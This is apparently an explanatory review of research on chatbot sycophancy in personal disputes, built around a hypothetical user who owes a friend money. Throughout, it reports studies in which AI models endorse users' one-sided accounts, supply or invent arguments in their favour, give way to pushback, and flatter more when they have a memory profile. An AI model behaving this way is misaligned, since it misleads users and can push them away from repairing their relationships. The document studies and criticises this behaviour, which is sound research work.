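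Both personas comforted users more than the default did. The friend persona endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist persona did the opposite. The friend agreed with the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist, and with the user's moral view of others 7 points more often, but it was no more likely to intensify the emotion. Endorsement was also more common for venting posts than for requests for advice, even after the researchers adjusted for topic and how negative the post was. If Joel asks his chatbot to act like a friend and then complains about Marta, he combines the two conditions that produced the most endorsement.

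The researchers then tested whether ordinary readers notice endorsement. They asked 94 American adults to mark the same nine behaviours in the replies, and compared their answers with those of two raters from a professional counselling programme. Both trained raters agreed that an Endorse behaviour was present in 30 cases, and a majority of the ordinary readers spotted it in 18 of them (60%). Because there were only 30 cases, the 95% interval is wide, from 42% to 75%. The readers spotted 86% of Soothe behaviours and 67% of Reframe behaviours.

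The readers also rated the three personas about equally helpful, between 2.7 and 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 4. A company that relied on ratings like these would have no reason to prefer the therapist's replies, even though they contained less endorsement.

Trained raters also had trouble identifying endorsement. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the two raters was 0.80 for Soothe but only 0.40 for Endorse. The untrained readers may therefore have missed some endorsements because the category is hard to define. They also had no stake in the problems they read about. Joel might be less likely to notice an endorsement of his own conduct, because it could sound accurate to him. Chi and colleagues studied only the first reply to each post and did not measure its effect on anyone.

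### Arguments and motives the user didn't supply

When a chatbot endorses Joel's opinion, it adds only its approval, but when it offers a new argument, he has something more to use against Marta. That argument may be wrong in ways he can't see.

*Social Sycophancy* describes a user who asked whether it was wrong to leave bags of trash on a tree branch in a park that had no bins. GPT-4o said the user was not in the wrong and called the "intention to clean up" commendable. It also shifted part of the blame to the park by adding that people usually expect public parks to provide bins. The top answer on Reddit instead added an argument against the user: parks omit bins so that visitors will take their trash home.

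Klem and Peters quote a DeepSeek reply to a user who disliked how close a best friend was to the user's ex-boyfriend. The reply cited an "unspoken 'code'" between friends and declared that the friend was breaking it. Many people believe in such a code, but the friend may not, and she wasn't there to object when the reply gave the user a rule to cite against her.

A reply can also slant the account of a dispute by leaving out the other person's perspective. In one of their later experiments, Cheng and colleagues instructed a chatbot to treat users' actions as justified. Fewer than 10% of its replies raised the other person's perspective, a far smaller share than when a chatbot was given the opposite instructions. Ordinary chatbots have no such instructions, so this figure doesn't measure how often they ignore the other side.

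The examples show that models add new arguments or motives in the user's favour, but none of these studies counted how often they do, and there is no good estimate. The closest measure comes from Chi and colleagues, who found that about 19% of replies intensified the user's emotion. That measure would miss a reply that invents a motive for Marta in an even tone.

### When agreement is warranted

Chi and colleagues point out that a chatbot's moral agreement can be appropriate when the user has suffered a real injustice. They see a problem when the chatbot treats an uncertain interpretation as settled.

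Suppose Joel pastes in Marta's text from January, which reads "pay me when you can". The chatbot then has good reason to agree that she set no deadline. But the text doesn't show that he couldn't have paid by September, or that it was reasonable to pay nothing for eight months. Without the text, even the claim about the deadline depends on his memory. Some sentences in his message can therefore warrant more agreement than others, which a single verdict of right or wrong can't reflect.

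A chatbot that refuses to take a position may still seem to side with the user. Cheng and colleagues tried writing neutral replies for their experiments and found that people often read them as approval. If Joel asks whether he is in the wrong and gets four tips for managing stress, he may reasonably conclude that he isn't.

A better reply would explain that the answer depends on what Joel and Marta agreed. If Joel promised to pay by March, he is six months late and owes Marta an apology as well as the money. If she told him to pay when he could, the question is whether he could have paid something by now. The chatbot could also ask to see their messages from January. It would then have some of Marta's own words, although Joel would still choose which ones to paste.

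## What an agreeing chatbot does to a person in a dispute

If a chatbot tells Joel that he did nothing wrong over the $600, he may become more certain of it, give up on apologizing to Marta, or calm down. Researchers have measured all of these effects, but they compared agreeing chatbots with different things: chatbots that disapproved, chatbots that took no side, a blank document, and no chat at all. These different comparisons may explain much of why their findings disagree.

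### Conviction and willingness to apologize

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with preregistered analyses on 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Reddit readers had blamed the writers of these posts, while GPT-4o had produced responses clearing them. Participants, who didn't know Reddit's verdict, read a reply that either endorsed their actions in the dilemma or blamed them, as Reddit readers had. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how strongly they intended to repair the relationship.

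In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The sycophantic side of the comparison was realistic, because that chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

The table shows how average ratings after sycophantic replies differed from those after non-sycophantic ones.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Repair intentions |
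|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts. After sycophantic replies, people's average rating of how much they were in the right, estimated from the percentages, was about 5.1 to 5.3 in all three experiments. After non-sycophantic replies, it was about 3.3 and 3.6 in the imagined dilemmas but 4.2 in the real conflicts. People may find it harder to accept criticism of something they really did, or more of them may have had a good case, since the real conflicts weren't chosen for being the participant's fault.

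Tone made no significant difference to either outcome, and a machine-like endorsement worked about as well as a warm, chatty one. It also didn't matter whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI, although they trusted the supposed AI less and rated its advice as worse. Reminding Joel that he is talking to software would therefore probably not protect him.

Participants who considered the adviser more objective showed larger effects on both outcomes, and people often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair". The researchers did not assign these opinions at random, though, so some participants may have called the adviser objective because it had already convinced them.

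The ratings all measure intentions that people stated minutes after the reply. The messages they wrote in the imagined dilemmas are a little closer to behaviour. In those messages, about 75% of people apologized or admitted fault after a non-sycophantic reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one, though they risked nothing by apologizing to an imaginary friend.

Whether weaker repair intentions are a bad result depends on who was at fault. In the imagined dilemmas, most readers would probably say the participant owed an apology. In the real conflicts, the researchers had only the participant's account. Some participants may have planned to apologize for something that wasn't their fault, and a disapproving chatbot could have strengthened that plan. But the measure also covers trying to improve the situation, which can be worth doing even for someone who did nothing wrong.

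### Disapproval or neutrality as the alternative

The non-sycophantic chatbot in these experiments disapproved of what the user had done, so the differences in the table combine the effect of agreement with the effect of criticism. In the real conflicts, the average rating for feeling in the right was about 5.2 with the sycophantic chatbot and 4.2 with the other one. The experiment had no neutral chatbot and no group that talked to nobody, so its results don't show how much of this difference came from each effect. The difference would be due entirely to criticism if people who had talked to nobody would have averaged 5.2, and entirely to agreement if they would have averaged 4.2.

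Two of the same researchers later worked on experiments with a neutral chatbot, designed to present several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing with the user. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a reply with no instructions about taking sides, then had it remove any remaining validating language.

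Most of their paper concerns how people feel about friends and family after weeks of using such systems. They also ran a preregistered study with 1,099 people to test whether a sycophantic AI worsens users' opinion of the person they are in conflict with. After one conversation about a conflict scenario, participants who had used the sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

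The study was probably large enough to find an effect like the earlier ones. If its 1,099 participants were split into two equal groups, it would detect a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations four times out of five. The confidence intervals from the chats about real conflicts imply effects of roughly 0.6 standard deviations on feeling in the right and 0.25 on repair intentions. The AI's sycophancy probably wasn't too weak, either. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 391 people, participants rated the sycophantic AI 0.73 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for making them feel validated and recognizing their strengths.

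Two main explanations remain, and these studies can't separate them because they changed both the comparison and the outcome. One is that criticism produced much of the earlier difference, so the difference shrank when the comparison became neutral. The other is that feeling in the right differs from blaming someone else. Joel could conclude that he did nothing wrong because he and Marta misunderstood each other. He would then think better of his own conduct but no worse of hers.

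The second explanation fits the results on blame better than those on perspective-taking. Cheng and colleagues suggested that sycophantic replies make people less willing to repair a conflict by focusing them on themselves, since the replies seldom mentioned the other person's point of view. If so, people should have become worse at taking that point of view, especially compared with users of a chatbot designed to present several. The null result counts against this mechanism, at least for a single conversation.

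The choice of comparison probably explains much of the difference, because in other experiments the apparent effect of sycophancy changed with the comparison even when the outcome measured was the same. To settle the question for quarrels, researchers would need to assign people to an agreeing chatbot, a neutral one, a disapproving one or none, and measure conviction, blame, perspective-taking and repair in all four groups.

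### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the missing group. They gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30. Participants decided, for example, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to invest money, whether to cooperate with a partner who might not, and how much of a competition winner's prize to give to the loser. The researchers took all the tasks from an earlier project, so they couldn't pick ones that favoured a particular result.

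For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then assigned them at random to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or no chat. Each chat began with an editable, ready-made message describing the task and the participant's leaning. After chatting for two and a half to four minutes, participants made their final choice, usually with real money at stake.

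The main measure was the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. If agreement pushes people further in the direction they already leaned, this gap should grow. The table shows the gap in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chat.

| Condition | Share of chatbot's arguments favouring the user's leaning | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
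| No chat | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot favoured the user's leaning but still brought the two groups 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, though only ten of those reductions were at least marginally significant. In one task, about how much people would pay for coffee, the gap widened by a marginally significant amount. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap about as wide as it would have been without any chat.

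The last two rows show how much the choice of comparison matters. Compared with no chat, the more sycophantic chatbot did not drive people apart, but it failed to bring them together. An experimenter who compared only the two chatbots would find that the gap was almost 0.2 standard deviations wider with the more sycophantic one, and might conclude that the extra sycophancy drives people apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% predicted that the ordinary chatbot would widen the gap. Only 10% predicted that it would narrow the gap by as much as it did. Respondents had just answered a question about how sycophantic the chatbot would be, which may have led them to expect more harm.

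The groups most likely moved closer together because the chatbot told people things they hadn't considered. On tasks with a correct answer, a chat improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The gap between the groups narrowed more when the chatbot offered a larger share of opposing arguments or stated more facts. Longer chats did not bring the groups closer, so extra time to think is a weaker explanation. These are correlations within the experiment, because participants' own messages helped determine what the chatbot wrote.

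### How much should agreement count as evidence?

Whether agreement misleads Joel depends partly on what he thinks it means. Suppose he starts out 60% sure that he is in the right. Let a be the chance that the chatbot would agree with him if he were right, and b the chance that it would agree if he were wrong. If his initial confidence is p, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives his confidence after it agrees:

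p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If Joel takes the chatbot for a fairly honest judge, he might assume it would agree with him 90% of the time if he were right and 30% of the time if he were wrong. Its agreement then raises his confidence from 60% to 82%, and a second agreeing reply raises it to 93% if he treats it as independent evidence. But if the chatbot would in fact agree 90% of the time whether or not he was right, its agreement is not evidence that he is right. He should have stayed at 60%, even though he reasoned correctly from his mistaken belief about the chatbot.

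Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a person who shares a guess about the world with a chatbot and receives examples chosen to fit it. They prove that if the person mistakes these for an unbiased sample, each example makes that person surer of the guess. Across many people, the average belief in each possible answer stays where it started, so the group gets no closer to the truth while its members become more certain of different things.

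One experiment tested this with 557 people and a number puzzle. Participants saw 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. If a participant guessed "increases by two", a chatbot instructed to confirm guesses would offer 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule. With that chatbot, 8.4% of participants found the rule. With an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% did, and their confidence rose about as much as with the confirming chatbot. When the chatbot instead showed even numbers chosen without regard to the guess, 29.5% found the rule.

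Conlon and Schwardmann describe what happens if people know about the slant. Suppose Joel realizes that the chatbot would agree with him 90% of the time if he were right and 60% of the time if he were wrong. Agreement now raises his confidence only to 69%, while criticism from a system that tends to flatter him lowers it to 27%. He should expect agreement 78% of the time and criticism 22%, so his average confidence afterwards is still 60%. A user who correctly allows for the slant can therefore learn from a biased adviser without becoming more confident, on average, that he is right.

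Some of their results fit this account. The narrowing effect weakened when the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic than people were used to, and people who used AI less than once a week moved less toward the opposite group. But frequent and infrequent users may differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not measure how much slant participants expected.

### From paid decisions to personal quarrels

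In the decision tasks, the chatbot had a full description of the problem, so it could point out a fact or consideration that the participant had missed. Joel's chatbot has only his account of the dispute. It can tell him that lenders often worry about bringing up a debt, or that eight months is a long time to go without repaying anything, but it can't tell him that Marta remembers a deadline in March. His quarrel resembles the number puzzle in this way, because the examples people received there depended on what they had already guessed.

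The participants also had little to defend. A participant leaning toward sending a stranger $1 had formed that preference a minute earlier and could change it without embarrassment, whereas Joel, to change his mind, would have to admit that he has treated a friend badly since January. Conlon and Schwardmann caution that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identities are involved, such as in politics or conflicts between people.

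Their results did not differ significantly between moral and non-moral tasks, which is some evidence that the narrowing isn't limited to puzzles and investments. The competition prize task was the closest to a dispute, but participants in it decided between two strangers. None of the tasks asked people to judge their own past behaviour toward someone they knew.

A dispute also has no exact equivalent of two groups moving closer together. People who leaned in opposite directions were describing the same task to the chatbot, whereas Joel and Marta would describe different agreements if each asked for advice. A chatbot could give each of them accurate advice about the agreement described and leave them as far apart as before. The figure of 0.22 standard deviations therefore can't serve as an estimate for quarrels. The warning against inferring a chatbot's effect on people from the wording of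 its replies still applies.

### Political attitudes

Political topics are a better test of whether agreement hardens opinions people care about. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to validate the participant's view and another to question it, and gave a third no special instructions. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

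Brief conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and increased their certainty, while the disagreeable chatbots reduced both. These results don't show that people came to dislike the other party more.

Later papers summarize this work differently, but their summaries are compatible because they refer to different versions of the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues cite it as evidence that one conversation with a sycophantic AI can make political views more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann write that it found no effect of standard models, and that chatbots explicitly instructed to agree or disagree sometimes shifted attitudes. The experiments support the claim that a chatbot can harden political attitudes when someone instructs it to agree, but not the claim that an ordinary chatbot did so in a short conversation.

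Comparing only the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots would have exaggerated the effect of agreement, because the two moved people in opposite directions. The experiments on personal conflicts made this kind of comparison.

The third political experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the separate effects of one-sided facts and validation, which sycophantic replies usually combine. Some of the agreeing chatbots supplied facts for the participant's side, while others only validated the participant. The one-sided facts were the main reason participants' views became more extreme and they became more certain, whereas validation mainly accounted for how much they enjoyed the chat.

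Other experiments also suggest that arguments sway people more than flattery does. In the decision tasks, the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. In the number puzzle, 11.8% of people found the rule with a chatbot whose only special instruction was to praise their thinking, no worse than the 5.9% who found it with the ordinary chatbot. In the imagined dilemmas, a warm tone made no difference to how far people thought they were in the right. Joel will probably enjoy the conversation more if his chatbot praises his patience, but he is more likely to change his mind about what he owes if it gives him three reasons why friends shouldn't expect prompt repayment.

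In the political experiments, people thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. That makes it less likely that users correct for the slant, because they have no reason to discount agreement that seems unbiased and have a reason to ignore criticism that seems biased. People may be better at allowing for a slant when dividing $3 than when discussing abortion or their own behaviour.

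### Calmer but less willing to apologize

Chatbots can also make angry people less angry. In *Managing Anger*, Li and Shih asked 1,208 American employees to describe a recent event at work that had angered them, then discuss it for at least five rounds with what they believed was either an AI or a human expert, though GPT-4o wrote all the replies. Average anger fell from 5.31 to 4.10 on a scale from 1 to 7.

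The chatbot had instructions to help people reinterpret the event rather than simply agree with them, for instance by considering that a colleague might be dealing with personal problems. Psychologists call this cognitive reappraisal. For some participants, the chatbot also named their emotion, treated it as legitimate and expressed the same feeling. Among those who knew they were talking to an AI, anger fell by 1.18 points with this emotional validation and by 0.92 without it.

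Every participant had a chat, so some of the overall drop may have come from writing about the event or from the passing of time. The difference between the two kinds of reply is better evidence because the researchers assigned them at random, but it is only about a quarter of a point. The label also affected anger. Without the added validation, replies that seemed to come from a human expert reduced anger by 1.24 points, compared with 0.92 for replies labeled as AI. In the imagined dilemmas, the same kind of label did not affect people's judgments. Perhaps the apparent source of a reply matters more when it offers comfort than when it makes an argument.

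In a smaller experiment, described in Singapore Management University's *When No One's Around to Listen*, the doctoral student Hu Meilan had 150 undergraduates recall a frustrating experience with another person. Each student vented to Snapchat's My AI for ten minutes in one session and wrote about the experience in a Word document in another, a week apart. The chatbot reduced intense emotions such as anger, fear and frustration more than writing did. It had no such advantage for sadness or stress, and it didn't make the students feel less lonely or better supported.

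Chatbots can reduce anger while making people less willing to apologize, because anger is usually about what the other person did, while an apology usually depends on regret about one's own behaviour. Joel is angry with Marta for her post and feels guilty about the money. If a chatbot soothes him and tells him he did nothing wrong, it may relieve both feelings. He is then less likely to send her a cruel text, but also less likely to call and apologize.

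Some evidence for this comes from outside AI research. Cheng and colleagues cite a study by Hafenbrack, LaPalme and Solal, which found that mindfulness meditation reduced people's guilt and therefore their efforts to make amends. Like a soothing chat, meditation can relieve an uncomfortable feeling that would otherwise prompt someone to act.

People may also feel that they have already talked about the dispute enough. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral AI, then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had talked about it enough, by 0.26 standard deviations. Because participants were thinking about a confidant rather than an opponent in a dispute, the result is only a hint about whether Joel would still want to talk to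 Marta.

Calming someone down could also make reconciliation easier. Li and Shih cite earlier research in which angry people were less likely to take another person's point of view. A sycophantic chat might improve perspective-taking by reducing anger, but weaken it by presenting only one side of the dispute. If these effects were about equal, they would cancel out, which could be one reason for the null result among 1,099 people. This is a guess, because none of these chatbot experiments measured anger, guilt and repair intentions in the same people.

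The workplace experiment shows that a chatbot can comfort people without endorsing their account. Joel's chatbot could write that Marta's post must have stung, then ask whether she might have been counting on the money. That reply would give him a reason to be less angry with her while leaving open whether he owes her an apology. Li and Shih did not ask participants whether they planned to make amends with the colleague who had angered them, so their experiment doesn't show whether such a reply would also preserve the wish to repair the relationship.

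## How the effect builds up over turns, weeks and model updates

Most of the experiments on quarrels ended after one conversation. But Joel can go back to his chatbot the next evening, and what he types will depend partly on its earlier replies. This feedback can occur over three time scales. Within a conversation, Joel complains about Marta, the chatbot agrees, and he complains more strongly. Over weeks, he may get used to agreement and take more of his troubles to the chatbot and fewer to his brother. Over months, ratings from Joel and millions of other users can help train the next model, which may then agree more readily with everyone.

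### Two copies of one model

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot. The person voices a suspicion, the chatbot strengthens it by validating it, and the stronger suspicion becomes part of the text the chatbot responds to.

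They tested the idea with 300 simulated conversations. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, played a user with some degree of paranoia. Another played the chatbot, with one of six personalities that ranged from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions. Each conversation lasted ten turns and began with the user wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of a team lunch. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

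The more paranoid a message from the user or chatbot was, the more paranoid the other's next message tended to be, even after the researchers accounted for the other's earlier paranoia. The coefficient was 0.450 from user to chatbot and 0.374 from chatbot to user. These are average links between messages, so paranoia didn't necessarily rise in every conversation.

If we read the coefficients as points on the scale, one extra point of paranoia in the user's message adds roughly 0.45 points to the chatbot's next message, which adds 0.45 × 0.374, or about 0.17 points, to the user's next message. Over repeated exchanges, this would amplify the initial increase by only about a fifth. But each side may also carry over some of its own paranoia from one message to the next. If both carried over more than about 60%, their influence on each other would be enough to make paranoia keep growing.

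In the simulation, GPT-4o-mini, playing the chatbot, tended to write more paranoid replies after more paranoid messages. This is decent evidence for the chatbot's half of the loop. The simulation is very weak evidence that a person would become more paranoid in response, because the "user" was the same model, instructed to act like a suspicious person. Language models tend to continue in the vein of the text they receive, and here that tendency affected both sides of the conversation. Joel, unlike the simulated user, can get bored, notice that the chatbot agrees with everything, or go to bed. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that we can learn little about human thinking from simulated users, and they present the result as groundwork for studies with people.

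### What a longer history does to the reply

A chatbot's reply to a user's tenth message depends on the nine before it, and many chatbots also keep notes from earlier conversations. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how this context affects replies. For two weeks, 38 American students sent their everyday questions to a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini, about 90 questions each. The researchers then gave five models ten new requests for advice, based on Reddit posts in which readers had blamed the writer. The models answered with no history, with a student's real conversations, or with a short profile of the student that a model had extracted from them.

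The table shows how often a reply failed to suggest that the user had done anything wrong, and how many percentage points each kind of history added to that rate.

| Model | No history | With real conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
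| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |

Gemini 2.5 Pro cleared about three in ten users of blame without a memory profile and about three in four with one. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts in the profile. How well a model understood a student's personality did not significantly affect how much it agreed with them. Some models also became more agreeable after unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini.

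Political explanations followed a different pattern. The researchers asked two of the models to explain a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how well each explanation matched their own views. Access to a student's history made no difference on average, and explanations moved toward the student's views only when the model could infer them.

The study shows that a chatbot can answer the same request more approvingly when it has a history with the user, and that testing models without that history can understate the problem. The histories were about coursework, recipes and other things the students had asked about, and each request was a single message with no follow-up, so the study doesn't show a grievance growing. The results also depend heavily on the model. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, did not change significantly with either kind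 of user history.

Researchers can test the loop more directly by having a user push back. If Joel's chatbot tells him he should have paid something by now, he may answer that it doesn't know Marta. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had a simulated user repeatedly dispute a model's answers to factual questions. GPT-5.4-mini ended up with the right answer 59.6% of the time with no special instructions, and 81.9% of the time when it was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement. Most of the changed answers came in the first few turns. A chatbot that gives in this quickly can end up on the user's side even in a short conversation, though a dispute over a fact differs from one over a friendship.

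Something similar happens in real use. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of conversations with its own model as evidence that users can push a chatbot toward validating them, and that sycophancy is most common in advice about relationships. Researchers can see a chatbot yielding to an insistent user in such transcripts, but they can't tell whether the user would have become just as angry writing in a diary.

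### Why careful reasoning may not prevent a spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, argue that even a user who reasons perfectly can fall into a delusional spiral. Their evidence is a mathematical model with simulated users. They had in mind cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe.

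In the model, a user is unsure whether a claim is true and starts at 50%. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure of one side, she argues for that side 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each one has a 3 in 5 chance of pointing toward the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π, it picks whatever best supports the opinion she just stated, and invents a fact if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two real facts at random.
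4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The researchers first assume that she treats every report as honest and randomly chosen. Each report then multiplies her odds in favor of the side it supports by 1.5 (3/5 ÷ 2/5). One supporting report raises her confidence from 50% to 60%, and five raise it to 88%. Once she has heard twelve more reports for one side than for the other, she is over 99% sure of that side. Chandra and colleagues call it a catastrophic spiral if she becomes 99% sure of something false within 100 rounds.

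The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven levels of π, the chatbot's rate of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals were very rare when the chatbot was never sycophantic and happened in half the conversations when it always was. Even at a π of 0.1, they were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot supports whatever the user says in each round without steering her toward any particular belief, and small early differences in what she says decide what she ends up believing.

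The researchers also tested a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic chatbot at every level of π above zero. Both gave false information, but only the sycophantic chatbot's reports depended on what the user had said, which created a feedback loop.

If a user has come to state the false view almost every time, an impartial chatbot gives her a fact that supports it in 40% of rounds, so her belief tends to drift back toward the truth. A sycophantic reply always supports the false view. Once more than about 17% of replies are sycophantic, she gets support for it in more than half of all rounds, and her belief drifts further from the truth.

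Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts helps less than one might expect, because it can still choose which facts to mention. If it has two real facts to choose from, at least one will support the false view 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). A user who keeps stating that view then gets more support than opposition once about 42% of replies are sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimated sycophancy rate of 50% to 70% for leading models, though the estimate comes from tests on older models and is only a rough guide to π. In Joel's case, a truthful chatbot could mention that Marta never put a date in writing and that his rent went up, but leave out that eight months is a long time.

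Warning users also helps but doesn't solve the problem. In another version of the model, the user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and keeps estimating how sycophantic it is. Spirals become much rarer, but when π is between 0.1 and 0.5 they are still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above that, the flattery is so obvious that she learns to ignore it. An informed user is worse off with a chatbot that selects true facts than with one that invents them, probably because selection is harder to detect.

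Bayes' rule limits how often an informed user can go wrong. If she starts at even odds and has an accurate picture of how chatbots behave, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thought possible. This limit doesn't apply to the naive user. Chandra and colleagues argue that even small risks matter when chatbots have so many users, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people.

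This also explains how the model can be compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which an ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings. They measured average choices after chats of up to four minutes. A spiral that takes at least a dozen rounds and affects a small minority would hardly show up in such an average.

The model fits a private quarrel least well in its assumption that the user hears about new, independent evidence in each round. Joel's dispute has only a handful of facts, and the chatbot got nearly all of them from him. If it tells him in three different ways that Marta never set a date, a perfect reasoner would count that once and stop at 60%, but Joel would reach 77% if he counted it three times. So a perfect reasoner should be safer in a private quarrel than in the model, while an ordinary person may be in more danger, depending on how much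 repetition persuades him. Nobody has measured this over a long conversation about a real dispute.

Real people also respond to flattery in ways the model leaves out. According to Chandra and colleagues, transcripts show that Torres came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy but kept spiralling. They cite other research in which some users became more sceptical when they noticed sycophancy, while others considered it acceptable or even desirable.

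### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the best test so far of what happens over a longer period. They randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations of at least seven turns each over three weeks. They chose from 16 topics involving possibly unwise things they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o and kept no memory of earlier conversations.

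The table compares the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as a source of advice | 0.19 smaller |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 0.20 lower |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
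| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference |

By the end, users of the sycophantic AI only slightly preferred taking a personal problem to friends and family over taking it to the AI. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale than that of people who used the neutral chatbot.

Average satisfaction with social contact was 5.51 out of 7 with the sycophantic chatbot and 5.70 with the neutral one. The difference is small, and the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory in advance. Satisfaction was measured in surveys during the three weeks, but the group without a chatbot filled in surveys only at the start and the end, so there is no baseline without AI. The sycophantic chatbot may have made people less satisfied, or the neutral one may have made them more satisfied.

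The researchers suggest that people judge their friends against the chatbot. Users of the neutral chatbot felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, and its size statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in satisfaction. This analysis can't prove the order of events, but a shorter experiment supports the idea. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand the same problem.

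The danger for Joel would be that he starts to find his brother harder to talk to than the chatbot, because his brother tells him to pay Marta something this week while the chatbot tells him he has been under a lot of pressure. If Joel takes the next quarrel to the chatbot first, he hears less from someone who might have corrected him, and the chatbot's version of events influences him more.

The trial covered only the beginning of that loop. Participants became more inclined to ask the AI, but the researchers fixed the number of conversations, so participants could not talk to it more often. Participants also spent as much time with other people as before.

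There was also surprisingly little build-up, and the effect seemed more like a quick shift than a steady escalation. The change in where people wanted to go for advice appeared early and then persisted. Of the measures taken after each conversation, only feeling understood by the AI kept rising, and it rose with the neutral chatbot as well, though less steeply. People did not become more certain of their views over time, and those with the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain than those with the neutral one. A chatbot that remembered earlier conversations might produce more growth, given how memory profiles affected some models in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. Three weeks is also short compared with the years people may spend using these systems.

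The effects were not concentrated among people with few friends or a strong prior trust in AI. By contrast, two studies by OpenAI and MIT, which Dohnány and colleagues cite, linked heavy chatbot use to loneliness and emotional dependence, mostly among the most isolated users. That link is only a correlation, and loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more, so the trial is better evidence of the chatbot's own effects.

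### From ratings to the next model

The slowest loop runs through preference training, which moves a chatbot toward replies that score well on a reward model built from people's ratings. Shapira and colleagues describe the result with a formula. If a starting model gives answer y with probability p₀(y), and the reward model gives that answer the score r(y), the trained model gives it with probability

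p(y) = p₀(y) · e^(βr(y)) / Z

Here β is how hard training pushes toward high scores, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

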